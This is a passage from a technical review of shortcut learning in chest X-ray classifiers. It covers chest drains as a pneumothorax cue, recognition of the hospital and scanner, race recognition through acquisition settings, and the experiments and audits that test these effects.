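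Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, tested whether the relative difficulty of two features determines which one a network uses. They stacked two small pictures in one image so that either was enough to predict the label, then blanked out the upper one after training. When the upper picture was a handwritten digit and the lower one a harder-to-classify item of clothing, accuracy dropped to 51%, about chance. When the upper picture was a photograph, which is harder still, accuracy stayed at 99%. With two features of similar difficulty, accuracy averaged 69% and varied widely between training runs. They conclude that a spurious feature does harm only if it is easier for that particular network than the true feature.

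Prediction depth measures how difficult an image is for the network. At each layer, the image is assigned the most common label among the 29 training images with the most similar internal activations. The prediction depth is the first layer after which this label no longer changes, so a low value means an easy image.

For the chest drain experiment, Murali and colleagues trained a 121-layer network to detect pneumothorax in ChestX-ray14 images shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels. The mean prediction depth was 53 for a set in which every pneumothorax patient had a drain and 75 for a set in which none did. Predictions for many images settled at layers 4 and 40 during the first pass through the training data and stayed there. Predictions for harder images settled around layer 88 only as training continued. Saliency maps, which show the regions that most affect an output, highlighted drains and other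 artefacts in the early layers. The AUC was 0.94 when the pneumothorax patients had drains and 0.74 when they did not, with the same healthy patients in both comparisons.

These results fit the idea that the network learned drains early, but they don't isolate the drain as the cause, because the size of the pneumothorax may also differ between the two groups. Some of the drain labels are probably wrong, because they came from a detector that the team trained on Boston images using mentions of drains in the reports.

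### What later work confirmed and qualified

Later studies mostly support the account of early learning, though largely on artificial data. In *Complexity Matters* (2024), the network learned the true feature more slowly when the spurious feature was simpler or the correlation was stronger, but it did eventually learn it, in a separate group of neurons. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that a simplified network learns a spurious feature faster at first if the feature is frequent and strong enough.

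Researchers disagree about how completely networks favour the easy feature. In 2020, Shah and colleagues paired digits with photographs and found that the networks' predictions depended entirely on the digits. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits this task and finds that the strongest components of trained networks do respond to the photographs. A network may therefore contain information about the harder feature that barely affects its output.

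The training algorithm also affects how much a model relies on an artefact. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, with Muon, a newer one that learns features more evenly. In tests on digit images with a spurious pixel, stochastic gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint, because the digit was the dominant feature, and Muon did better when the pixel was bright.

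It is also uncertain whether simplicity is the real cause. *Position* (2026) reviews evidence that networks learn differences between the average images of each class before they learn more complex patterns. A marker in a fixed corner would show up in the average image, whereas a thin line in varying places would mostly blur away. But the paper also raises the possibility that networks favour frequent patterns, and that simple patterns happen to be frequent.

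Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, found that planted noise affected the earliest layers of a model trained on CheXpert, while small planted squares mainly affected later layers. A check of early layers could therefore miss a small marker. Boland's earlier version of the prediction-depth test also needs a reference dataset without the shortcut, as noted in *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024). Real X-ray collections rarely provide one.

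More training data can help or hurt. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The total length is the number of bits needed to describe the model plus the bits needed to correct its predictions for each image. A complex model of the lung beats a simple drain detector once the correction bits it saves across all images exceed the extra bits needed to describe it. If it takes 20,000 more bits to describe and saves 0.1 bit per image, it wins with more than 200,000 images.

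By the same reasoning, training on still more data should favour complicated cues specific to one hospital, because the most accurate predictor uses every available clue. Marty and colleagues found both transitions in networks trained on digits with added colours and watermarks. They did not test medical images, so there is no estimate of how much data would produce either transition for X-rays.

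### Skewing the training data on purpose

*Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2020) used artificially skewed data to test whether diagnostic models use the features they can detect. The data came from MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure at a Michigan hospital. At least two clinicians had judged from each Michigan patient's chart and images whether the patient had pneumonia or heart failure.

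The team first trained networks to detect personal attributes, pacemakers and small differences in image processing. For sex, the AUC was 0.96 in Michigan and rounded to 1.00 in both MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. For age, it was 0.72 in Michigan, 0.90 in MIMIC-CXR and 0.95 in CheXpert. Networks could also predict from the Boston images whether a patient had Medicaid insurance (AUC 0.70) or was married (AUC 0.65). The patient's age alone predicted insurance equally well, so the network may only have been estimating age.

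They then linked each attribute perfectly to the diagnosis in the training data. In one version, all patients with heart failure were women and all the others were men. The public datasets have no heart failure label, so they used pneumonia as the diagnosis there. The test data had no such link between attribute and diagnosis. For comparison, they also trained models on similarly sized data without the link.

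When sex was the linked attribute, the AUC on the unskewed test patients fell from 0.81 to 0.66 in Michigan, from 0.78 to 0.53 in MIMIC-CXR and from 0.82 to 0.63 in CheXpert. It also fell for age, body mass index, race, insurance and marital status, although the fall for age in Michigan could have been due to chance. It did not fall for pacemakers, even though they were very easy to detect. The pacemaker test was weak because only about 5% of its 757 training patients had heart failure. The result for race is weaker still because there were only roughly seven cases among its 679 training patients.

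Changing the link in this way also changes which patients are in the training set. To avoid that, Jabbour and colleagues blurred the Michigan images with one of two slightly different filters and made the choice of filter depend on the diagnosis. They tried three pairs of filters, which a network could tell apart easily, moderately well or with difficulty. Without the link, the AUC for heart failure was 0.82. With it, the AUC fell to 0.53 for the easy pair, 0.51 for the moderate pair and 0.62 for the difficult pair. (A separate significance test found no clear fall for the difficult pair, which is hard to square with the last figure.)

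As a remedy, they pretrained the network on the two public datasets, trained it on pneumonia in the Michigan patients without the skew, and then froze everything except the last layer, which they adjusted on the skewed heart failure data. The table gives results for the Michigan patients.

| Attribute linked to heart failure | AUC for detecting the attribute | Heart failure AUC without the remedy | With public pretraining only, all layers adjusted | With the full remedy |
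|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Age 63 or over | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Body mass index 30 or over | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Race (Black or not) | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Pacemaker | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Filter, easy pair | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Filter, moderate pair | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Filter, difficult pair | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

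The recovery is substantial, but only part of it comes from blocking the shortcut. The AUC for pacemakers rose from 0.55 to 0.86 even though the skew had caused no measurable harm there, and most of that gain came from pretraining on more X-rays. The remedied model's heart failure scores still separated women from men with an AUC of 0.84, down from 0.92, whereas a model that ignored sex should score about 0.5. The remedy recovered the least performance for the filters that were easiest to tell apart, and its benefit largely disappeared for the easy and moderate pairs when the pneumonia data were themselves strongly skewed. The results for personal attributes and pacemakers come from only 111 test patients, so small differences in those rows mean little.

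The filter experiment is good evidence of cause, because the patients stayed the same and only the link between filter and diagnosis changed. It cannot show how often models trained on ordinary data take such shortcuts, because real links, such as the one between drains and pneumothorax in PadChest, are imperfect. Zech and colleagues (2018) deliberately changed how common pneumonia was at each hospital, so their experiment has the same limit.

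### Shortcut testing

Ordinary data pose a further difficulty because an attribute such as age can be a legitimate clue. Older people, for example, have more pleural effusions. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) vary how much information about age a model contains and check whether its errors then depend more or less on age.

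Researchers gave an effusion model for ChestX-ray14 a second output that predicts age from the same internal features. During training, the error signal from the age output can strengthen the age information in these features or, with its sign reversed, remove it. The researchers trained five models at each of 25 settings of this signal, 125 in all. They then froze each model and trained a linear probe, a simple predictor, to read age from its features. A large probe error meant that little age information was left.

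Brown and colleagues also measured how much each model's rates of missed disease and false alarms changed with age. If these differences shrink as age information is removed, the model was using age as a shortcut. They summarised the relationship with a rank correlation, which is negative when larger errors in predicting age go with smaller differences in performance.

| Training data | Correlation | Reading |
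|---|---|---|
| Original, with a three-year gap in mean age between patients with and without effusion | −0.224 | Weak shortcut |
| Resampled to widen the gap to 11.2 years | −0.668 | Strong shortcut |
| Resampled to match the ages | 0.116, not significant | No shortcut detected |

Widening the age gap raised the average AUC from 0.882 to 0.901 but made performance much less equal across ages. As in the drain calculation, using the shortcut raised the score on an internal test.

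The amount of age information in a model was, by itself, a poor guide to how much its performance varied with age. Among models that could predict age to within about nine years, performance changed by an average of 1.6% per decade of life in those trained on matched ages and by 47% in those trained on the widened age gap. The method also showed that a CheXpert model for cardiomegaly used race as a shortcut. By contrast, changing the age information in a skin disease model had no clear effect for acne, although patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others and the model performed worse for older patients. The worse performance probably had another cause, such as acne looking different in older skin.

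Shortcut testing shows whether a shortcut is present but does not measure how much harm it does. It is reliable only if the training signal widely varies how much attribute information the model encodes and each subgroup has enough patients. Brown and colleagues tested age and race, not acquisition artefacts. A similar test for chest drains would also need drain labels for patients without pneumothorax, whom the hand-made labels for ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert do not cover.

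## Recognising the hospital and the equipment from the image

Pooling X-rays from several hospitals gives a network more training images, but it also lets the network learn which hospital has more disease. When Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) wrote *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, they knew of no earlier work that had tested X-ray networks on images from hospitals not used in training. They trained some networks to identify the hospital and others to detect pneumonia, using 158,323 frontal images from three American hospital systems.

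### Three hospital systems

The largest set was ChestX-ray14, with 112,120 images from the NIH. Mount Sinai in New York supplied 42,396 images and Indiana University's network supplied 3,807. Pneumonia was labelled in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

Part of this gap reflects a real difference between the patients. Most Mount Sinai images were portable X-rays of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The labelling widened the gap, because the Mount Sinai software counted an image as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than the one used for the other two hospitals. The cause makes no difference to a network in training, because a Mount Sinai image is far more likely to have the pneumonia label either way.

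The network that identified the hospital was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai (99.98%) and 737 of 771 from Indiana (95.59%). Accuracy may have been lower for Indiana because it had only about 2,700 training images.

Zech and colleagues used the network's last convolutional layer, which divides the image into a 7 by 7 grid, to locate the evidence for the hospital. For 100 NIH images, they calculated what the network would have predicted from each region alone. On average, 35.7 of the 49 regions were each enough to predict the NIH with a probability of at least 95%, and the count ranged from 21 to 49 per image. The corners contributed most, and in several examples the strongest evidence was the metal laterality token. Covering the token would not have hidden the hospital, because so many other regions were also enough to predict it. However,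 the count overstates how many separate parts of the image identify the hospital, because each position in a deep layer also draws on pixels well outside its own square.

### Two departments in one hospital

The problem remains even when a model is trained and used at a single hospital. Zech and colleagues trained another network to tell whether Mount Sinai's portable X-rays came from the inpatient wards or the emergency department. It classified all 5,805 inpatient and all 449 emergency test images correctly.

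The team found the explanation only afterwards, by looking through the images. The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm machines. The Fujifilm images had inverted greyscale in the archive and distinctive text that gave the side and noted the portable machine.

Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so a model could in principle use the department as a shortcut, but it would gain little. With these prevalences and test numbers, ranking the portable images by department alone gives an AUC of only about 0.51, because nearly all the images come from the wards and the two prevalences are not far apart. Even perfect recognition of a source is therefore weak evidence of how much a disease model could gain from it.

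### How far the hospital alone can go

The table below gives the AUCs of the pneumonia networks. The last row gives the AUC of a ranking that ignores the image and scores each patient by the average pneumonia prevalence at their hospital. Zech and colleagues added this ranking after outside reviewers had read the analysis.

| Training data | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Both, pooled | Indiana test |
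|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| NIH and Mount Sinai | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |
| Hospital prevalence only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.861 | – |

The hospital ranking has only two possible scores, high for Mount Sinai and low for the NIH. It works like the drain detector described earlier, and its AUC is the mean of its sensitivity (the share of pneumonia images that get the high score) and its specificity (the share of other images that get the low one). The published prevalences and test-set sizes are enough to calculate both:

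- Mount Sinai has 8,388 test images. At 34.2%, about 2,869 have pneumonia and 5,519 do not.
- The NIH has 22,062 test images. At 1.2%, about 265 have pneumonia and 21,797 do not.
- Sensitivity = 2,869 / (2,869 + 265) = 0.916.
- Specificity = 21,797 / (21,797 + 5,519) = 0.798.
- AUC = (0.916 + 0.798) / 2 = 0.857.

The reported AUC is 0.861. The small difference probably arises because pneumonia was slightly more common in the Mount Sinai test images than in the whole set. The accuracy, sensitivity and specificity that Zech and colleagues report for those images imply a prevalence of about 35.7%, which raises the calculated AUC to about 0.86.

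An AUC of 0.86 would look respectable for a pneumonia model, but this ranking can't distinguish between patients within either hospital because they all have the same score. The pooled network shows a milder form of the same effect. Its overall AUC of 0.931 is much higher than its AUCs for Mount Sinai (0.805) and the NIH (0.733) separately. These separate results are close to what the single-hospital networks achieved on their own patients, so pooling the data barely changed how well the network could distinguish Mount Sinai patients with pneumonia from those without it.

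The rest of the 0.931 comes from comparisons between hospitals. In about three-quarters of the pairs that make up the pooled AUC, the image with pneumonia and the image without it come from different hospitals. Ranking by hospital alone gets almost 98% of these pairs right, and the published AUCs imply that the pooled network got about 98% right too. The network trained only at Mount Sinai had no NIH images, so it could not learn the difference in prevalence, but it still got about 89% right. It therefore achieved much of the separation between hospitals without learning how common pneumonia was at each, perhaps because Mount Sinai's patients were visibly sicker. The further gain from 89% to 98% is what one would expect if the pooled network had learned to use the hospital as a cue, but its more varied training images could also have helped in other ways.

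The networks' probabilities, like their rankings, were less accurate on images from the other hospital. A calibration plot compares a model's predicted probabilities with how often the disease is present, and a well-calibrated model has a slope of 1. The slope was 0.047 for the Mount Sinai network on NIH images and 10.4 for the NIH network on Mount Sinai images. Each network's probabilities reflected the disease prevalence in its training data.

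### Changing only the prevalence

To isolate the effect of prevalence, Zech and colleagues drew five cohorts of 20,000 patients, each with 10,000 from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. In every cohort, 5% of patients overall had pneumonia, with equal rates in men and women, but the division of cases between the hospitals varied. They trained a network on each cohort and tested it on unseen patients from the same two hospitals and on the Indiana images.

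The column for the hospital alone in the table below is calculated from the prevalences in the same way as the 0.857 above.

| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at the NIH | AUC of the hospital alone | Internal AUC | External AUC (Indiana) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
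| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The balanced network performed about equally well in both tests. As the cases became more concentrated at one hospital, the internal AUC rose, but the AUC at Indiana did not.

The networks must have learned which hospital had most of the cases in their particular cohort, because the AUC on the internal test rose whichever hospital that was. It rose from 0.739 to 0.849 when almost all the cases came from the NIH. If the networks had ignored the hospital and Mount Sinai's patients simply looked sicker, concentrating the cases at Mount Sinai would have made the test easier, but concentrating them at the NIH would have made it harder. This evidence that a disease model uses the hospital comes from conditions more extreme than most real collections, although the true difference in prevalence between Mount Sinai and the NIH was nearly thirtyfold.

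The experiment firmly establishes that a network trained on a skewed cohort scores higher internally than externally. Such a network probably also scores lower externally than one trained on a balanced cohort, but this is less certain because Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for the external AUC is 0.552 to 0.730 for the network trained on the cohort most skewed towards Mount Sinai, which overlaps with the interval of 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced one.

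Differences in labelling also make internal and external scores harder to compare. An image labelled positive for pneumonia at Mount Sinai because the radiologist mentioned the possibility might have been labelled negative in Indiana, where curators read the reports and assigned the labels by hand. A network could therefore lose accuracy in Indiana without using any shortcut. Zech and colleagues add that an external score can even exceed the internal one, for instance if the external images are carefully selected clear cases.

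Pooling the data may still have helped. The network trained on all the NIH and Mount Sinai data fell from 0.931 internally to 0.815 in Indiana, but the two single-hospital networks scored only 0.725 and 0.756 there. With 39 cases, this advantage could be chance, though it suggests that the benefit of more varied images can outweigh the harm from a learned hospital effect. The drop from 0.931 mainly shows that the internal figure was inflated. A hospital that relied on that figure when choosing the software would have been misled, even if the pooled network was the best of the three.

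### Naming the dataset

The images from the hospitals in that study differed in obvious ways, including tokens and inversion. Dack and Dai tested how well networks could still identify an image's source after these differences were removed. They took 100,000 frontal images from each of the four main public datasets and split them so that no patient appeared in both the training and test sets. The networks received only the images.

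Three types of network could do the task. On images cropped to the lungs with the top corners covered, AlexNet, a design from 2012, had an average F1 score of 97.82, and a vision transformer, a more recent type that processes an image as a series of patches, had 95.43. ResNet50, a 50-layer network from 2015, scored highest. The researchers then removed different kinds of information from the images, retraining ResNet50 each time.

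| What the network received | F1 score of ResNet50 |
|---|---|
| Cropped image | 99.28 |
| Heart, lungs and adjoining vessels only | 98.96 |
| Cropped image with random changes in intensity, smoothing and blurring | 98.3 |
| Cropped image cut into patches and shuffled | 97.81 |
| Cropped image shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels | 97.35 |
| Cropped image shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels | 93.67 |
| Outlines of the organs and bones | 88.62 |
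| Filled shapes of the organs and bones | 86.59 |
| Cropped image with all pixels shuffled | 62.52 |

Shuffling the pixels destroys every shape and texture and leaves only the number of pixels at each shade of grey. The researchers had also scaled each image to the same average brightness and spread. A score of 62.52, against about 25 for guessing, means that the distribution of greys alone is often enough to identify the dataset. Shuffling whole patches instead keeps the texture within each patch, and the score returns to nearly 98.

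Perhaps more surprisingly, the network still identified the source of most images at 32 by 32 pixels. At that size, a chest X-ray has no legible text or fine lines, and most traces of file compression should have disappeared. Blurring also did little to hide the source, but Dack and Dai used blur as one of several random changes during training, so their result doesn't show how well a network trained on sharp images would identify the source of blurred ones.

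Dack and Dai conclude that intensity and texture drive the recognition and that anatomical structure is largely irrelevant. The claim about intensity and texture is well supported, but the claim about structure goes too far, since outlines alone yielded a score of 88.62. The structures also differed in size between datasets. The area outside all of them took up 39.9% of the average CheXpert image and 30.0% of the average PadChest image, while the left lung took up 12.2% and 16.8%. Tighter cropping at one hospital could produce such a difference, as could sicker patients who were lying down and could not take a deep breath.

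Projection may help a network identify the dataset, because Dack and Dai mixed PA and AP images and the datasets contain them in different proportions. It cannot be the only clue, since Rafferty and Rajan obtained near-perfect results with a similar classifier on PA images alone. The design cannot show whether a network recognises a dataset by its patients, its machines or the way its files were prepared.

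### Recognising the manufacturer

In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) applied 18 publicly available foundation models to 20,000 X-rays from ReXGradient-160K, a dataset that covers 79 sites and records the scanner's manufacturer. Foundation models are large networks that developers train once on a broad collection of images and that others then use unchanged to turn an image into a list of numbers. None of the 18 was trained to recognise equipment. Some were trained on chest X-rays, and others on microscope slides, retinal photographs or everyday pictures.

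From these numbers, a linear probe identified the correct manufacturer out of 15 for 85.7% of the images, on average across the models. Always choosing the most common manufacturer would have been right for 31.9%. The probe identified the correct institution out of 37 for 46.6% of the images, compared with 20.3% for always choosing the most common one. Manufacturers are probably easier to recognise because several institutions use the same make of machine.

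Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also measured how closely the models agreed on which X-rays resemble each other. For each image, they compared the images that two models picked out as most similar to it. Agreement varied from image to image. Considered separately, the dataset an image came from explained 48% of this variation, the projection 36% and the 14 disease findings 10%. These shares overlap because patients, projections and diseases differ between datasets. After allowing for the other factors, the dataset explained 13.8% and the findings 0.7%.

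A disease classifier built on such a model therefore starts with features that already contain information about the equipment. This setting is more realistic than a network trained specifically to identify the hospital. However, no pair of models agreed significantly more or less on images from one manufacturer than on images from several. The study did not test whether classifiers built on these features give different diagnoses for different manufacturers.

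### Exposure, projection and the recognition of race

Acquisition can also affect a network's ability to recognise a patient's characteristics. In 2022, *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* reported that networks could identify patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, which radiologists do not attempt. Body size did not explain their performance. A model given only body mass index reached an AUC of 0.55, while the image networks reached 0.92 to 0.99 within groups of patients with similar body mass index.

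The information may lie partly in the greyscale. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) investigated this in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray* by discarding the anatomy and analysing counts of pixel intensities. These counts depend on the exposure and the manufacturer's processing as well as the patient's body.

In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (*Nature Communications*, 2024), Lotter trained networks to predict race from images in CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. The networks' scores changed with an image's apparent exposure, field of view (how much of the body it shows) and projection. This was partly because technical features such as projection were unevenly distributed across racial groups in the datasets, so a network could predict race more accurately by using signs of how staff had taken the image.

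Even with this finding, acquisition may explain only part of the recognition. A feature can shift a network's scores without being the main source of its accuracy, and body features that vary between groups may also contribute.

Lotter also asked whether the same technical differences contribute to underdiagnosis, which *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* defined in 2021 as falsely declaring a patient healthy and examined in under-served patient groups. A disease model usually applies one threshold to all images, even if its scores tend to be higher in one view than in another. Lotter set a separate threshold for each view, without using race, and this reduced the difference in underdiagnosis between racial groups.

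As an invented example, suppose that a model with a single threshold misses 30% of sick patients in PA images and 10% in AP images. In one group of patients, 80% of the sick have PA images, so the model misses 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 26% of them. In another group, 40% of the sick have PA images, so the model misses 18%. If separate thresholds for PA and AP images bring the miss rate to 20% in both projections, it is also 20% in both groups. This removes the eight-point gap, although neither the model nor the correction used race.

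Using separate thresholds changes the distribution of errors. Lowering the PA threshold catches more disease in PA images but causes more false alarms, while raising the AP threshold does the opposite in AP images. Separate thresholds also don't change how the model ranks images within each projection, so they cannot help if it detects lung disease less accurately in one group. Still, Lotter's thresholds reduced the gap, which is good evidence that acquisition was one of its causes.

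### Recognition without use

A network's ability to recognise race does not show that disease models use race, even though these models miss more disease in some racial groups. Lotter's results suggest that at least part of this gap arises because the projection affects a disease model's scores and is also linked to race. Similarly, a network's ability to recognise the hospital does not show that disease models use that information. Dack and Dai did not train their networks to diagnose disease, and they write only that disease models may be affected by the differences they found.

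Zech and colleagues' pneumonia models relied only partly on recognising the hospital. A network that used nothing but the hospital would have had an AUC of 0.5 among Mount Sinai patients, whereas the pooled network had 0.805. *AI pitfalls and what not to do*, a 2023 review, overstates the problem when it describes these models as predicting pneumonia by learning where the X-rays came from. It makes a similar claim about models for COVID-19.

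The balanced cohort in the prevalence experiment is the clearest example of this distinction. Its images came from the same two hospitals as those in the skewed cohorts, so a network could very likely have told the hospitals apart just as easily. But pneumonia was equally common at both, so knowing the hospital gave no advantage, and the network did no better on their patients than on Indiana's.

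## Comparing results with and without chest drains

Researchers can get some evidence of whether a trained model uses chest drains from its scores on a test set. They sort the pneumothorax images by whether a drain is visible and calculate an AUC for each group, usually against the same images without pneumothorax. When both groups share these comparison images, the overall AUC is the average of the two group AUCs, weighted by group size, so a model can do badly in the smaller group without losing much overall.

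### An audit of missed cases

Later studies build on the comparison by Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. They tested Zech's rebuilt version of CheXNet, a 121-layer network that a Stanford team trained on ChestX-ray14 in 2017.

The team discovered the role of drains when a radiologist reviewed the model's false alarms and missed cases for common features and noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the pneumothorax images in the test set for drains and found that 80% had one. The model's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 with drains and 0.77 without. Murali and colleagues later obtained similar figures with machine-made drain labels.

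CheXNet thus did worse on the patients who most need detection, since an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, whereas a drained one is usually harmless. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warn that a regulator could approve a model because of its overall result even though it performs poorly on these patients. But the group without drains also includes some patients who have already been diagnosed, because doctors leave some small collapses to heal under observation.

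Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020), in *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, applied this clinical point in a search for missed diagnoses. They ran a pneumothorax model, a drain detector and report-reading software on 20,000 examinations. The system flagged the 62 examinations in which the model found a pneumothorax, the report did not mention one and the detector found no drain. A radiologist confirmed that nine of these were missed cases.

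Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also compared the positive predictive value, the share of flagged images that have the disease. It was 0.90 with drains and 0.60 without. Part of this difference may arise because the test set had four times as many cases with a drain as without. If the same false alarms count against both groups and the model finds the same share of cases in each, a value of 0.60 for the smaller group implies 0.86 for the larger one. The unequal number of cases does not bias the AUCs in this way.

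An audit depends on what the auditor notices, so the team also tried to find the subgroup automatically. They divided the model's internal features for the pneumothorax test images into two to five clusters with k-means, which groups points around shared averages. Among clusters of more than 100 images, they looked for a pair with very different error rates. Drains were present in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error one. A person still had to look at the clusters to see what distinguished them. The same procedure produced no useful division in a collection of arm X-rays.

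### Repeating the comparison on CheXpert

In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues repeated the comparison with different training data and labellers. They trained networks on between 4,000 and 24,000 CheXpert images, half of them with pneumothorax, using three networks for each training set size. Two data science students labelled the CheXpert test images for drains and discarded any they could not agree on. For ChestX-ray14, the team used the radiologist's labels from the earlier audit. Each comparison had 300 images with pneumothorax and 300 without.

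| Test images | Training images | AUC with drains | AUC without drains | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 4,000 | 0.802 | 0.698 | 0.104 |
| CheXpert | 8,000 | 0.831 | 0.722 | 0.109 |
| CheXpert | 16,000 | 0.848 | 0.758 | 0.090 |
| CheXpert | 24,000 | 0.847 | 0.767 | 0.080 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 4,000 | 0.753 | 0.582 | 0.171 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 8,000 | 0.768 | 0.633 | 0.135 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 16,000 | 0.768 | 0.644 | 0.124 |
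| ChestX-ray14 | 24,000 | 0.811 | 0.655 | 0.156 |

More training images raised the AUC in both groups, but the difference between them remained at every training size and in both datasets.

None of the 300 images without pneumothorax had a drain, so a perfect drain detector would have an AUC of 1 in the comparison with drains, without using the lungs. In the comparison without drains, the same detector would have an AUC of 0.5. The networks had AUCs of 0.847 with drains and 0.767 without. They must have reached 0.767 entirely through other features of the image, because no image in that comparison contained a drain.

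This choice of negatives also leaves out patients whose lung has re-expanded while the drain is still in place. A drain is most misleading in these patients, and the test cannot show how often a model would wrongly flag them.

### Could undrained cases simply be harder to see?

The gap could also arise in a model that ignores drains, because drained collapses tend to be larger and easier to see.

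Rueckel, Trappmann and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Confounding Thoracic Tubes and Pleural Dehiscence Extent*, addressed this objection with over 6,400 X-rays of patients lying down, all from the LMU university hospital in Munich and annotated for both drains and pneumothorax size. Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues (2022), in *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, broke down nearly the same collection by size, measured as the widest gap between lung and chest wall. Drains were present in 72% of pneumothoraces under 1 cm, 76% between 1 and 2 cm, and 72% over 2 cm. Drained cases in this collection were not noticeably larger than undrained ones.

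The Munich images also include 627 patients with a drain but no pneumothorax, whom a model can misclassify if it treats a drain as a sign of pneumothorax. Rudolph and colleagues tested how well CheXNet distinguished these patients from patients with a pneumothorax but no drain. Its AUC was 0.593 for the smallest pneumothoraces, 0.483 for the middle size group and 0.550 for the largest, so the model did barely better than chance even when the pneumothorax was over 2 cm wide. When they compared patients who had both a pneumothorax and a drain with patients who had neither, the AUC ranged from 0.801 to 0.875.

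This failure is hard to see in the overall result because misleading pairs are rare. In Munich, 73.3% of patients with a pneumothorax on one side had a drain, compared with 13.1% of patients without pneumothorax. If we randomly pair patients from the two groups, a model that relied only on drains would rank 64% of pairs correctly (0.733 × 0.869) and 3.5% incorrectly (0.267 × 0.131). It couldn't separate the patients in the remaining pairs, where both have a drain or neither does.

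*Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* (Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues, 2021) notes that some drained patients classed as having no pneumothorax may still have a little air that is not visible on the X-ray. A few of the apparent false positives could therefore be correct. This is unlikely to explain an AUC near 0.5 for the largest collapses, which should still be distinguishable from such a small amount of air.

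Another set of images from Rudolph and colleagues shows that doctors can recognise pneumothorax without seeing a drain. It consists of 563 standing X-rays from the emergency unit, none with a drain. CheXNet had an AUC of 0.719 for pneumothorax on these images, compared with the 0.889 its developers had reported on ChestX-ray14. Three radiology residents had a combined AUC of 0.964, and three residents from other specialties had a combined AUC of 0.837.

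Label errors are another possible cause of the gap. A drain confirms that something was wrong with the patient's chest, but an undrained image may be labelled positive only because the software misread the report. Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.94 on undrained cases that are truly positive, but a share *e* of those labelled positive have no pneumothorax and the model scores them no higher than other negatives. The measured AUC is then 0.94(1 − *e*) + 0.5*e*. For this to equal the 0.77 in the original audit, 39% of the undrained positives would have to be mislabelled.

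Graf and colleagues' test set makes this explanation less likely, because radiologists had reviewed its 1,962 images and settled their disagreements. Of the 195 images with pneumothorax, 156 showed a drain and 39 did not. The team compared its own models with CheXNet and published models by Sze-To and Wang (2019) and Majkowska and colleagues (2020).

| Model | AUC, all | AUC with drains | AUC without drains |
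|---|---|---|---|
| CheXNet | 0.895 | 0.914 | 0.816 |
| Sze-To and Wang | 0.844 | 0.858 | 0.787 |
| Majkowska and colleagues | 0.940 | – | 0.890 |
| Graf and colleagues, image cropped to the lungs | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.941 |
| Graf and colleagues, four patches from the top and bottom of the lungs | 0.932 | 0.946 | 0.878 |
| Graf and colleagues, model that outlines the pneumothorax | 0.921 | 0.919 | 0.927 |
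| Graf and colleagues, all three combined | 0.958 | 0.960 | 0.948 |

With reviewed labels, CheXNet's gap is 0.10, compared with 0.17 in the original audit, so wrong labels may have caused some of the earlier gap.

The table also contains the best evidence that the gap depends on the model and not only on the images. Majkowska and colleagues' model and the lung-crop model have almost the same overall AUC, but only the first does worse on images without drains. If those images were simply harder, both models should do worse on them. This evidence is weak, though, because an AUC of 0.94 based on 39 positive images has a margin of error of about ±0.05.

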